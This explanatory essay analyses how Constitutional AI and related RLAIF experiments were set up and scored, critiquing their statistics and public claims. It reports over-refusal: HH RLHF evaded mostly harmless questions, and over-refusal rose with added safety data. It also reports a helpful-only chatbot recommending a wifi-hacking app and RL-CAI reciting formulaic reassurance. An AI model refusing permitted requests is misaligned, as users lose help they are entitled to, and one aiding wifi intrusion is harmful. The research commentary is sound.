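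A low rate of broken rules can also come from evasiveness, since a chatbot that declines every request will rarely threaten or insult anyone. DeepMind's researchers measured usefulness separately. When people asked Sparrow factual questions, they judged that it gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. So Sparrow probably didn't avoid breaking rules by refusing everything, but the result is only weak evidence of how it handled sensitive requests. In the one refusal that DeepMind published with the announcement, a user asks how to hotwire a car. Sparrow gives a reason for declining, which is that it was trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law, and offers to talk about something else.

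## December 2022: how the Constitutional AI experiment was set up

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a chatbot that declines harmful requests, explains why, as Sparrow did, and stays in the conversation. They also wanted to avoid collecting new human labels whenever they changed the chatbot's goals. They wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply it, first to rewrite harmful answers and later to choose between pairs of answers.

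The researchers used supervised learning to train a chatbot, SL-CAI, on the rewritten answers. They then trained SL-CAI further with reinforcement learning based on the AI's choices. They compared the resulting chatbot, RL-CAI, with HH RLHF, a chatbot trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Rewriting a harmful answer

The process begins with a chatbot that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on helpfulness labels alone. It follows instructions well. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app for the purpose (the researchers made the app up). The researchers then ask the chatbot to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The chatbot's critique is that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They next ask it to rewrite the answer without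 the harmful content. In its revision, the chatbot calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

The researchers kept the user's question and the revised answer and discarded everything in between. The result looked like an ordinary exchange, so they could repeat the same steps on it. They did this four times for every prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consisted of an instruction for the critique and one for the revision. Many of the principles describe harm in general terms and overlap heavily. Others cover something specific, such as sexism, criminal advice or suitability for children.

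Drawing a principle at random for each round can change an answer in odd ways. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. In the second critique, the model writes that this answer is perfect. In the fourth, it writes that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final revision no longer mentions that theft is a crime. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate, but that the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

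The model also sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. To prevent this, the researchers put sample critiques and revisions in front of each request. (One of the samples has a slip in it, and says that arson "should be condoned".)

They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the helpful chatbot, on the revised answers. The data came from these prompts:

| Prompts | Written by people | Written by a model | Answers per prompt |
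|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team | 42,496 | 140,335 | 4 revisions |
| Helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 | 2 answers from the helpful chatbot |

A pretrained model wrote about 77% of the 182,831 red-team prompts after seeing some examples. The rest were human-written and came from Anthropic's earlier crowdworker experiments. The training data also included the helpful chatbot's answers, to keep SL-CAI helpful.

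The paper is inconsistent about which revisions the researchers used. Its overview mentions only the final ones, while its method section includes those from all four rounds, which would make 731,324 revised answers. The method section is probably right, because the researchers also describe training versions of SL-CAI on revisions "up to and including" a given round.

### Choosing between two answers

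In the second stage, a language model replaces crowdworkers in judging harmlessness. SL-CAI writes two answers to each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers, marked (A) and (B), and a principle drawn at random from a second list of 16. Under one of these principles, the model must pick the less harmful answer by choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

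The text ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers read off the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option. If it gives (A) a probability of 0.06 and (B) 0.02, they scale these to add up to one, which makes them 75% and 25%. They use these percentages as what they call a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that (A) was better.

The difference matters when the researchers train the preference model. If p is the label's probability for answer A, and d is the preference model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

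$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The loss is lowest when d, the gap between the two scores, equals log(p/(1−p)). For a label of 75%, that gap is 1.10. With a hard label, p is 1, and the formula becomes the one that Anthropic's researchers used for human choices, where a bigger gap always reduces the loss. Soft labels distinguish a narrow preference from a strong one, and Bai and colleagues found that they led to much better results than hard labels made from the same AI choices.

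In a variant of RL-CAI, the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing the better answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought. The researchers used the helpful chatbot as the feedback model because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. But its reasoning usually made the choice explicit, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Chatbots trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore raised probabilities below 40% to 40% and lowered those above 60% to 60%. With these limits, the largest target gap between the two answers' scores was 0.41, or about 70 Elo points.

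The remaining steps follow ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained a preference model on the 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons. They then used this model to train SL-CAI by reinforcement learning.

### Human labels for helpfulness

The experiment relied on human judgments of helpfulness, so the abstract's claim that a list of principles provides the only human oversight is true of harmlessness at most. Human choices about helpfulness made up about 43% of the preference model's training data. Earlier human choices had also trained the helpful chatbot that wrote the harmful drafts, the critiques and the revisions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this reliance elsewhere in the paper and call the preference model a human/AI hybrid. They expected that a pretrained model and extensive prompting could replace human supervision for helpfulness,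 but left that to future work. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), used only AI feedback to correct problematic traits and reports that adding human feedback on helpfulness significantly improved performance.

People also wrote the principles, which the researchers say were selected in a fairly ad hoc way. Anthropic noted in an April 2023 policy summary that these principles were not the ones it used for its commercial chatbot, Claude.

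### What differed from HH RLHF

Bai and colleagues trained new HH RLHF chatbots, which let them hold some things constant, including the hyperparameters (the settings that control training, such as the size of each adjustment).

| | RL-CAI | HH RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | About 1.28 million, just over half of them red-team prompts | The same |
| Hyperparameters for reinforcement learning | Those of the April experiments | The same |
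| Helpfulness labels | 135,296 human comparisons | Human comparisons, presumably the same ones |
| Starting model for reinforcement learning | SL-CAI | A pretrained model |
| Source of the answer pairs for harmlessness | SL-CAI | Older Anthropic models, mostly without reinforcement learning |
| Who chose between them | A language model | Crowdworkers |
| Labelling instructions | Pick the better answer under a randomly drawn principle | Provoke the chatbot, then pick the more harmful answer |
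| Form of the label | A probability | One answer better, the other worse |
| Harmlessness labels | 182,831 | Not stated |

The missing number in the last row is hard to estimate. In April, Bai and colleagues had about 44,000 human harmlessness comparisons, less than a quarter of the AI total. The December chatbots may have been trained with more, since labelling had continued and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons had grown from about 118,000 to 135,296. *Constitutional AI* also cites the red-teaming study as a source of human harmfulness labels. In a separate test, the researchers used preference models trained on "several hundred thousand" human labels. If HH RLHF used one of these, subtracting the helpfulness labels would leave more than 100,000 for harmlessness. RL-CAI could therefore have had four times as many harmlessness labels as HH RLHF, or about the same number.

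The starting models may matter more. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model already writes at least occasionally. SL-CAI had trained on hundreds of thousands of revised answers, many of them refusals with an explanation, so it could produce such answers from the first step. A pretrained model would have to come across them by chance. Bai and colleagues included the supervised stage largely to reduce the exploration needed later.

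Other evidence suggests that supervised training can account for much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that when a stronger model wrote the examples for supervised training, that training alone consistently matched or beat RLAIF, and adding AI feedback brought smaller gains. The paper did not compare AI with human harmlessness labels, but it shows why two chatbots used to compare feedback should start from the same model.

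Even a shared setting could affect the two chatbots differently. The April hyperparameters include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which would hold RL-CAI close to SL-CAI and HH RLHF close to a pretrained model. This probably made little difference, because the penalty is the drift multiplied by 0.001. In April the drift was typically below 100, so the penalty reduced a chatbot's reward by less than 0.1 units.

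The answer pairs probably had a larger effect. The April pairs held few good refusals for a preference model to learn from. SL-CAI wrote both answers in the new pairs, so many comparisons were presumably between two explained refusals, and the preference model learned from them which kind of explanation was better. It might have learned much the same thing from crowdworkers' labels on those pairs. The new pairs also resembled the answers that RL-CAI wrote early in reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this resemblance made the reward more reliable.

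The feedback model and the human labellers had different instructions, and the researchers could still change only the feedback model's. Three of its 16 principles for choosing between answers ask for helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and three warn against answers that sound preachy, condescending, over-reactive or the like. The researchers tried rewriting principles to discourage harsh and accusatory answers, and thought this improved the chatbots' behaviour. After a rewrite, they could relabel every pair by running the feedback model again. They kept the human labels, so HH RLHF still trained on the kind of labels whose drawbacks they had described in April.

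Most of these differences probably favoured RL-CAI, but none of them is a flaw in Constitutional AI as a method. Being able to revise instructions and relabel data easily is a real advantage, and a developer choosing between the two recipes would want to know which worked better overall. For these particular recipes, evaluators judged RL-CAI more harmless than HH RLHF, though the evaluators' own instructions had also changed since April.

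The experiment does not show that AI labels were better than human labels. To test that, the researchers would have needed crowdworkers and the feedback model to label the same pairs under the same principles. They would also have needed to train the two preference models on equal numbers of labels and start both chatbots from SL-CAI. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism, writing that the earlier work "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback". In their own experiment at Google, they used the same answer pairs and starting model for both kinds of feedback.

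Comparisons within the Constitutional AI recipe are somewhat easier to interpret. RL-CAI is SL-CAI plus a further stage of training, so the gap between them measures the effect of that stage. However, nobody ran a version of the stage with human harmlessness labels, so part of the gap could come from reinforcement learning in general. The versions of RL-CAI with and without written reasoning differ in three ways, because the researchers also switched to a different feedback model and limited its probabilities.

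### No test of data volume

Bai and colleagues varied the size of the models, the number of revisions, the number of principles and whether the chatbot wrote a critique first, but not the number of AI labels. Every prompt got one label, and the preference model trained on all of them. Some of the paper's charts plot harmlessness against the number of sequences the chatbot trained on during reinforcement learning, but the number of labels used to train the preference model stays fixed. The experiment therefore didn't measure how harmlessness changes with the amount of synthetic safety data, and we can't tell from it whether 20,000 AI labels would have done as well as 182,831, or whether a million would have made the chatbot refuse too much.

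Researchers at Meta ran this kind of test with human labels in *Llama 2* (2023). They trained six versions of a chatbot on 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, while keeping the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples. With more safety data, average safety scores rose substantially and helpfulness scores stayed roughly level, but over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) became more common. It remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but was much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe called "Christmas Crack". The safety scores came from Meta's own reward model, so they have the same weakness as the preference-model scores in Anthropic's red-teaming study.

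The effect of adding safety data can also depend on the kind of harm. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and had GPT-4 judge the answers. As safety data increased, the share of harmless answers rose and then levelled off on prompts with malicious intent but no openly harmful content, but kept rising on prompts with explicitly harmful material. They suggested that safety training can teach a model how to respond to bad intent, but cannot easily supply knowledge the model lacks, such as which drug name refers to heroin. More safety data also tended to reduce general ability. A model trained on 14,000 selected safety examples scored 0.902 on harmful prompts from real users, compared with 0.775 for one trained on 60,000 examples with the standard method. Because the training method also differed, the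 selection of data may explain only part of that gain.

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) measured how often a jailbreak, an input designed to get around safety training, succeeded against versions of a small model trained on different numbers of preference pairs. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on the pairs without a separate preference model. The attack succeeded less often as the number of pairs grew, but the results at any given number also depended on how the researchers had selected the pairs. They repeated only the runs with 100 and 200 pairs, so the results for every other number come from a single run.

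The volume of synthetic data can mean the number of prompts, answers per prompt or labels. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, had a model write 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt and used automatic scores to pick a good and a bad one for training. Training for safety and helpfulness one after the other raised the harmless rate from 46.7% to 99.8% with 16 answers, 97.9% with 32 and 97.5% with 64. Harmlessness was already near its maximum with 16 answers, and adding more did not improve it. The researchers concluded that the prompts themselves limited what the model could learn.

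None of these curves can replace the missing one, because the models, labels and measures were all different. Bai and colleagues could have produced a rough version of it by training preference models on random subsets of the 182,831 labels they already had. In April, Anthropic's researchers had controlled for dataset size when they tested whether answers from newer chatbots made better helpfulness data. They trained one chatbot on about 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on an equally large mixture of older and newer data.

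## What the Constitutional AI scores showed

Crowdworkers judged RL-CAI, the chatbot trained on AI feedback, to be more harmless than HH RLHF, although RL-CAI's training used no human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues had workers compare the chatbots separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, so each chatbot received two Elo scores. They also scored snapshots of each chatbot saved at several points in its reinforcement learning. Among snapshots that were about equally helpful, workers judged RL-CAI's to be more harmless.

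From least to most harmless, the chatbots ranked helpful-only, SL-CAI, HH RLHF, and RL-CAI. RL-CAI is SL-CAI after reinforcement learning, so this second stage of training moved the chatbot from below HH RLHF to above it. The version of RL-CAI whose feedback model reasoned in writing seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without reasoning.

There are good reasons to take this result seriously. The workers wrote their own messages and could change their approach as they went, so the chatbots could not have just memorised answers to a fixed test. Using the whole curve also makes the comparison fairer, because HH RLHF's harmlessness score fell late in training and comparing RL-CAI with only its last snapshot would have exaggerated RL-CAI's advantage. RL-CAI also became more harmless without becoming much less helpful, a trade-off that had been the main difficulty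 in April. A developer who could get all this from a page of principles, instead of tens of thousands of human judgements about upsetting conversations, would have good reason to switch.

Matching the chatbots on helpfulness rules out one that earned its harmlessness score by refusing everything. A chatbot could still have earned its score by evading only provocative messages, because workers judged helpfulness in separate conversations, where they mostly asked for ordinary help.

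In their list of contributions, Bai and colleagues write that AI feedback led to performance "equaling or exceeding" that of human feedback on harmlessness. In their main results, they call RL-CAI "significantly more harmless" than the RLHF chatbots. They printed the Elo scores only as points on charts, so readers have to estimate the gaps between models by eye.

### How precise the scores were

The scores rest on 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, spread over 24 snapshots. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so the average snapshot took part in about 678 harmlessness comparisons. If the workers' choices were independent, evenly spread and fairly close, the standard error of the gap between two snapshots would be roughly

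$$174 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{678 \times 0.25} + \frac{1}{678 \times 0.25}} \approx 19 \text{ Elo points}$$

Here 174 converts preference-model units into Elo points, and 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between two evenly matched chatbots. A 95% confidence interval would then extend about 37 Elo points on either side of the estimated gap.

As in April, choices within a conversation were not independent, and HH RLHF probably made this worse. Bai and colleagues note that after an objectionable question, their earlier chatbot could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. It might therefore have lost several comparisons in a row because of one question. In the worst case, four choices from one conversation carry no more information than one, so the standard error doubles to about 38 points and the interval widens to 75 points on either side.

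So a gap of 100 points would be convincing under either assumption, but a gap of 40 would not. The "slight" differences between RL-CAI with and without written reasoning may well be noise.

The 24 snapshots form 276 pairs, so each pair got about 29 of these comparisons if the researchers spread them evenly. On its own, a head-to-head result from 29 comparisons has a standard error of about 64 points. The researchers don't give the breakdown, and they may have concentrated on the pairs that interested them most. Unless they did so, much of the measured gap between RL-CAI and HH RLHF comes from how each one fared against other chatbots, and depends on the assumption that a single scale can describe everyone's choices.

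### A new instruction for the workers

The researchers changed the workers' instructions between April and December, which makes the scores harder to interpret than sampling error does. In the earlier tests, workers chose the more harmless answer. For the December tests, the researchers also asked them to choose the more nuanced, open and thoughtful answer over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless.

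Bai and colleagues had a sensible reason for changing the instruction. They wanted a chatbot that explains its objections, and under the old instruction "I can't answer that" was as good an answer as any. But they applied the new instruction only to the tests. HH RLHF was still trained on labels collected under the old one, which the researchers say probably taught its preference model to reward evasiveness, and it was then marked down for being evasive. RL-CAI didn't have this disadvantage because several of its principles called for helpful answers.

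The gap in harmlessness between the helpful-only chatbot and HH RLHF was much smaller than it had been in April. Bai and colleagues believe this was because the new instruction lowered HH RLHF's score and raised the helpful-only chatbot's. They also suspect the instruction explains why HH RLHF's harmlessness score fell late in training. They think the chatbot became more evasive, and workers following the new instruction liked it less. The helpful-only chatbot's score fell too, but probably because it was becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests.

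A hypothetical example shows how much an instruction like this can matter. Chatbot A deflects every provocation and never gives a harmful answer. Chatbot B explains its objections but gives a harmful answer 10% of the time. In 100 comparisons, A's answer is less harmful in 10, and both answers are harmless in the other 90.

| Instruction | The 90 even cases | A wins | B wins | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
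| Pick the less harmful answer | Split evenly | 55 | 45 | A by about 35 |
| The same, but if they are equally harmless, pick the less evasive | All go to B | 10 | 90 | B by about 380 |

The answers are the same in both rows, but changing the tie-breaking rule turns a small lead for A into a very large one for B, even though B is more harmful. Under the second instruction, B would stay ahead until about half of its answers were harmful. Workers wouldn't have to follow the instruction strictly, because B would draw level with A if it won 56% of the tied cases and would lead if it won more.

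The example shows that a chatbot can score higher than its rival on harmlessness Elo, as Anthropic measured it in December, and still be more harmful. It is not evidence that RL-CAI was more harmful than HH RLHF. HH RLHF did not deflect everything, and nobody has shown that RL-CAI gave harmful answers more often.

One of the December results also suggests that the workers did not apply the tie-break as mechanically as in the example. The researchers found that the revised answers SL-CAI trained on were rarely evasive. If workers had preferred the less evasive chatbot in nearly every comparison, SL-CAI should have scored as clearly less harmful than HH RLHF. It scored as more harmful, so harm must still have counted for a good deal in their choices.

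After comparing sample answers from two chatbots, RL-CAI (the version with written reasoning) and HH RLHF, Bai and colleagues concluded that RL-CAI was "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive". If that is right, most of RL-CAI's lead on the "harmlessness" scale came from being less evasive. That would be a real improvement, and arguably the one the researchers most wanted, but it wouldn't mean that RL-CAI was less harmful.

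The researchers could have separated harmfulness from evasiveness using the conversations they already had. Asking workers first whether either answer was more harmful, and then which was more evasive, would have given two scores instead of one. Even a count of how often workers used evasiveness to break a tie would have helped.

The December tests also used different judges, who were workers from another company, Surge AI. Because the same pool judged all the December chatbots, this change does not by itself favour any of them. However, HH RLHF had learned one group's idea of harm and was then judged by another group, which is one more reason not to compare December's Elo gaps with April's. Bai and colleagues do not report how often the new workers agreed with one another or with the researchers.

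### A second measure, without the tie-break

The December experiment included another harmlessness measure that the new instruction did not affect. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict, from the text of a conversation, the 0-to-4 success ratings that testers had given in the red-teaming study. They then hand-picked 64 red-team prompts that the model had not trained on, had each snapshot answer every prompt 256 times, and averaged the predicted ratings across each snapshot's 16,384 answers.

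*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* calls the result an absolute harmfulness score. On this measure, the helpful-only chatbot became more harmful during training, while HH RLHF and both versions of RL-CAI became progressively less harmful.

For HH RLHF, these predictions conflict with the Elo scores. Late in its training, workers preferred its answers less and less on "harmlessness", while the model trained on testers' ratings predicted less and less harm. The researchers' explanation, that the chatbot was becoming more evasive, accounts for both trends. Testers trying to provoke it would have failed more often, and workers told to avoid evasive answers would have chosen it less often. The conflict is probably the best evidence in the paper that the tie-break against evasive answers affected workers' choices, at least for this chatbot.

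The absolute score does not establish which of the two was safer. Bai and colleagues describe the trends but do not say in the text whether HH RLHF or RL-CAI finished lower. They also warn that the scores may not be well calibrated, because testers may have differed on what deserved a 2 or a 4. Agreement among the people who rated those conversations had been low. The scoring model learned to predict roughly the average rating, so it inherited any limitations the testers shared, including their inability to tell working weapon instructions from convincing but made-up ones.

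The grader had also learned from conversations with older chatbots, few of which explained their refusals at any length, so it is unclear how well it scored explained refusals. An explained refusal often names the harmful thing under discussion, and a grader might wrongly score that as harmful. It might equally give too much credit for a disapproving tone.

Having 256 answers to every prompt makes the average for those 64 prompts very steady, but it is little help in estimating scores on other prompts. If the average score varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error from the choice of prompts would be 1/√64, or about 0.13 points, however many times the chatbot answered each one. Comparisons between chatbots should be more precise because they all answered the same 64 prompts. But the researchers chose the prompts by hand, and no formula can estimate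 how far those prompts differ from the ones they left out.

An average can also hide rare failures. A mean of 0.2 could come from answers that are all very slightly objectionable, or from a chatbot that is completely harmless 95% of the time and gets the maximum score of 4 the other 5%.

### Could a language model recognise harm?

All of RL-CAI's harmlessness labels came from a language model, so the method depends on that model choosing sensibly. To check this, the researchers asked the model to pick the better answer in each of 438 pairs, with each pair following a short conversation. Anthropic's staff had written the pairs and decided the correct choices.

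Of these pairs, 221 came from an earlier test. According to Bai and colleagues, the best of the April preference models scored 86% on that test, compared with an average of 75% that another laboratory had reported for people. By December, models were scoring well over 90%, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle kinds of harm. In some of them, the correct choice was a harmless and helpful answer, and the wrong one was evasive.

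Bai and colleagues compared two kinds of model for judging which of two responses was better. One was a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human choices. The other was a language model with no training in the task, which was given the two responses as a multiple-choice question. The language models improved with size, and the larger ones did significantly better when they reasoned in writing first. Averaging the answers from five samples of reasoning helped a little more. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, they were still behind the preference model. Bai and colleagues described them as "becoming competitive" and expected larger models to catch up.

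This result is encouraging for AI feedback, perhaps more than the gap suggests, because a model with no labels came close to one with several hundred thousand. However, the preference model had probably learned to favour evasive answers, which would have lowered its score on some of the new questions. An AI judge that matched its overall score might therefore still be worse at recognising plain harm.

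The answer key also reflects the views of the people who designed the method. In April, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers had agreed on only 63% of comparisons, so a model that chooses as the researchers would may not choose as the workers would. The researchers also wrote the principles, so they wanted a feedback model that would choose as they did. The test measures whether the model can apply Anthropic's idea of harm, not whether other people share that idea.

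Two smaller tests used conversations from the red-teaming study. In the first, models classified the chatbot's behaviour in each of 254 conversations as harmful or ethical. The researchers kept only conversations that both the original tester and an independent reviewer had rated at the very top or bottom of the scale, which removed borderline cases. In the second, models sorted 287 harmful conversations into nine types of harm. Larger models did better on both tests. Written reasoning and worked examples improved accuracy on the first.

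The probabilities that the feedback model attached to its choices were reasonably well calibrated on the new questions. When it gave an option a 75% chance of being better, that option was better about three times in four. Calibration matters here because those probabilities became the training labels.

### More revisions, more principles

The researchers also compared variants of the critique-and-revision stage to find out which parts of it affected the results. They scored these variants with preference models trained on human feedback instead of asking workers to judge them.

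With each round of revision, the answers scored higher for harmlessness. They also scored higher with a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, but lower with one trained on helpfulness data alone.

Bai and colleagues themselves advised caution about preference-model scores, and the labels give another reason to doubt these gains. If the December harmlessness model gave higher scores to less helpful answers, as April's had, an answer could have gained points in each round just by saying less. The falling helpfulness scores fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the chatbot had stopped helping with harmful requests such as how to steal groceries. From reading the answers, the researchers thought that revisions after the first only sometimes improved them further.

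Adding principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness score, but the researchers kept all 16 because they expected a larger set to produce more varied answers and so give reinforcement learning more to choose from. They report this as a finding in a chart caption, but in the text they call it an expectation that they had not studied quantitatively.

Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking only for a rewrite. Writing a critique first improved scores for small models but made almost no difference for large ones. This is not very surprising, since the critiques were often inaccurate, and it suggests that a large model mostly just needed to be told to remove the harmful content. They kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, although a critique that has little effect on the revision does little to explain it.

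### "Virtually never evasive"

*Constitutional AI* makes its strongest claim about evasiveness when it says RL-CAI is "virtually never evasive". It also calls the revised answers "rarely evasive" and RL-CAI "significantly less evasive" than HH RLHF. Neither the main text nor the appendices report how many answers anyone checked for evasiveness, who checked them, or what share they found evasive. The Elo scores don't show that share either, because they combine evasiveness with harm.

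An appendix to the paper prints example answers from HH RLHF and RL-CAI (with written reasoning) to the same 16 prompts, which the researchers took from other laboratories' papers. HH RLHF declines or deflects 8 of them, usually with a line such as "I'm sorry. I won't respond", while RL-CAI engages with all 16.

The difference is striking, but 16 prompts are too few to establish that RL-CAI is "virtually never" evasive. A model that was evasive 17% of the time would have about a 5% chance of giving no evasive answers to 16 randomly chosen prompts. These prompts were also not a random sample of provocations. Several are ordinary requests, such as explaining a piece of code or describing the moon landing to a six-year-old.

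The printed answers also appear to have been chosen to be typical. Bai and colleagues call them medians, presumably meaning the middle-ranked of 17 answers, as in their April paper. Printing only the median can hide anything a chatbot does less than half the time. If RL-CAI's preference model ranked evasive answers last, up to 8 of the 17 could have been evasive without any being printed.

Of the 8 example prompts that HH RLHF evaded, only one, about stealing from a grocery store, was a request for help with a crime. The model also refused to discuss why so many Black and Brown people are in prison or what career a woman might choose, and it replied that it didn't understand a nonsense question about eating socks after meditation. But when users described being hit by a husband or touched by a teacher, it gave direct and sensible advice, much as RL-CAI did. In this small sample, then, HH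 RLHF mostly evaded questions that were safe to discuss, a failing that later benchmarks measure directly.

It isn't always clear whether RL-CAI's answers should count as evasive. Asked about the best career path for a woman, it gives a long answer saying that any career she is passionate about would be a good one, and lists some fields. The user learns very little, although the model hasn't declined to answer or cut the conversation short. Raters might disagree about whether this is engagement or a politer way of avoiding the question.

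Measuring the rate of evasive answers properly would have taken little work, because the researchers already had 16,384 answers from each snapshot they had graded for absolute harmfulness. If someone had read a random 300 of RL-CAI's answers and found none evasive, they could have said with 95% confidence that the rate on those prompts was below about 1%.

### A new stock phrase

RL-CAI models could also be over-trained, becoming too harsh with people who asked harmful questions or adding the same comforting language to most of their answers. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The chatbot firmly rejects the idea, then tells the user that they are "valued and worthy exactly as you are". In another, a user asks whether terrorist attacks can ever be justified, and the chatbot ends its condemnation with "You are valid, valued,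 and cared for."

This was over-optimisation again, as in April, except that the easy way to a good score was now a warm explanation followed by reassurance.

The researchers had reworded principles and limited the labels' probabilities partly to get better and more varied answers. Looser limits, of 20% and 80%, helped only slightly. They judged the improvements largely by reading answers. The 16 printed samples, which Bai and colleagues do not describe as over-trained, still show traces of the habit. Four of them include the words "I'm here to support you", including the answer to the would-be shoplifter. One of the 16 suggests therapy to a user who asks whether Asians can be trusted.

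A count of evasive answers would have missed formulaic ones, because a chatbot that explains its objection and then recites stock wording has not evaded the question. Workers comparing two answers might have found the wording considerate the first time they saw it and tiresome by the fifth, but the researchers do not say how it affected the scores.

### What Anthropic claimed

Bai and colleagues write in the abstract, which Anthropic also posted as its announcement of the work, that they trained "a harmless but non-evasive AI assistant". Their evidence supports a comparison: RL-CAI was less evasive than the earlier chatbots, and crowdworkers judged it at least as harmless. Elo scores only compare chatbots, and no one defined a cut-off for "harmless" on the absolute score. In the introduction, they more carefully call the assistant "relatively harmless".

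In an April 2023 policy summary of the work by Bai and colleagues, Anthropic described the chart of the two Elo scores as showing a chatbot that is both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF. This went further than the paper, which reported that the chatbot was less harmful *at a given level* of helpfulness. Anthropic also suggested in the summary that Constitutional AI could increase resistance to red-teaming attacks.

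In May 2023, Anthropic wrote in a blog post that its model had "responded more appropriately to adversarial inputs" without being evasive. Engadget quoted this in an article titled *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*, a headline that describes a preference among crowdworkers as protection. If the post refers to the tests in the paper, the "adversarial inputs" were messages from workers trying to provoke a chatbot in conversation and 64 hand-picked prompts. Nobody in those tests searched systematically for an input that would defeat RL-CAI, or reported how often attacks on it succeeded.

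The researchers had not claimed that their chatbot would withstand an attack. They list robustness as a remaining issue and a major motivation for the work. Intensive training against attacks had seemed likely to make a chatbot refuse everything. The researchers hoped that if a chatbot could be harmless and still engage with people, developers could train it against far more attacks, including attacks written by other models, without making it useless. They also hoped to keep updating the preference model with fresh AI labels as the chatbot changed, and to have future systems reason about the hidden risks of what they were asked to do. The paper reports no experiments on any of these plans.

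Bai and colleagues also warn that replacing human feedback with AI feedback could make it easier to release a chatbot that hardly anyone has observed, with failures no one has foreseen. Collecting human feedback forces a developer to have people talk to the chatbot and read what it writes. Anthropic therefore says in its policy summary that Constitutional AI is no substitute for robust testing before deployment.

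## 2023: Google counts harmless answers under AI and human feedback

Lee and colleagues at Google ran a comparison much closer to the one missing from *Constitutional AI*. They trained a small chatbot twice from the same starting point, once with Anthropic's human labels and once with a larger language model's labels for the same pairs of answers. Before this training, raters judged 64% of the chatbot's answers harmless. Human feedback raised the figure to 76%, and AI feedback to 88%.

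The first version of the paper, from September 2023, covered only the summarising of Reddit posts. The researchers added the harmlessness task in a revision that December and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

### One chatbot, two sets of labels

The chatbot was an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, one of the smaller models in a family that Google released in 2023. The reward model (Google's name for a preference model) started as a copy of the same model. For human feedback, the researchers trained it on the more than 40,000 labeled harmlessness comparisons in the HH dataset, which Anthropic published in April 2022.

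For AI feedback, the researchers had the much larger PaLM 2 L compare the same answers. Its prompt told it to choose the more harmful response and gave two worked examples. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers recorded the probabilities PaLM 2 L assigned to "1" and "2", then swapped the answers and asked again. On summaries, it chose the same position after a swap in 18% of cases. They trained the reward model on the average of the two sets of probabilities, much as Anthropic had done with its soft labels.

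The AI labeller did get some help from human labels, because the researchers compared several prompts by how often its choices matched people's. For harmlessness, a bare instruction gave 69.4% agreement, asking for written reasoning gave 70.6%, and adding the two examples gave 72.1%.

The labeller's prompt had no counterpart to Anthropic's principles against preachy or unhelpful answers. In one of the prompt's two examples, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the answer marked as less harmful is a confused deflection that asks the user to explain. In the other, the less harmful answer engages with the question and offers general information. The prompt did not state which kind of answer Google preferred.

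The researchers also trained a separate chatbot for each task. Unlike RL-CAI and HH RLHF, the harmlessness chatbots got no reward for being helpful, so their training did less to discourage them from refusing everything.

### From win rates to a harmless rate

Raters ranked the chatbots' answers against one another for summaries and helpful dialogue. On the harmlessness task, ties were too common for ranking to work well, so raters marked each answer as harmless or harmful. The researchers called the share of answers judged harmless the "harmless rate."

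Unlike an Elo score, the harmless rate is an absolute measure. The share of harmful answers fell from 36% to 24% with human feedback and to 12% with AI feedback. On these prompts, the AI-trained chatbot gave half as many harmful answers as the human-trained one, though about one in eight of its answers was still harmful.

| Task | Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback | Reward-model accuracy, human labels | Reward-model accuracy, AI labels |
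|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Wins against the starting model | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | Wins against the starting model | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | Answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

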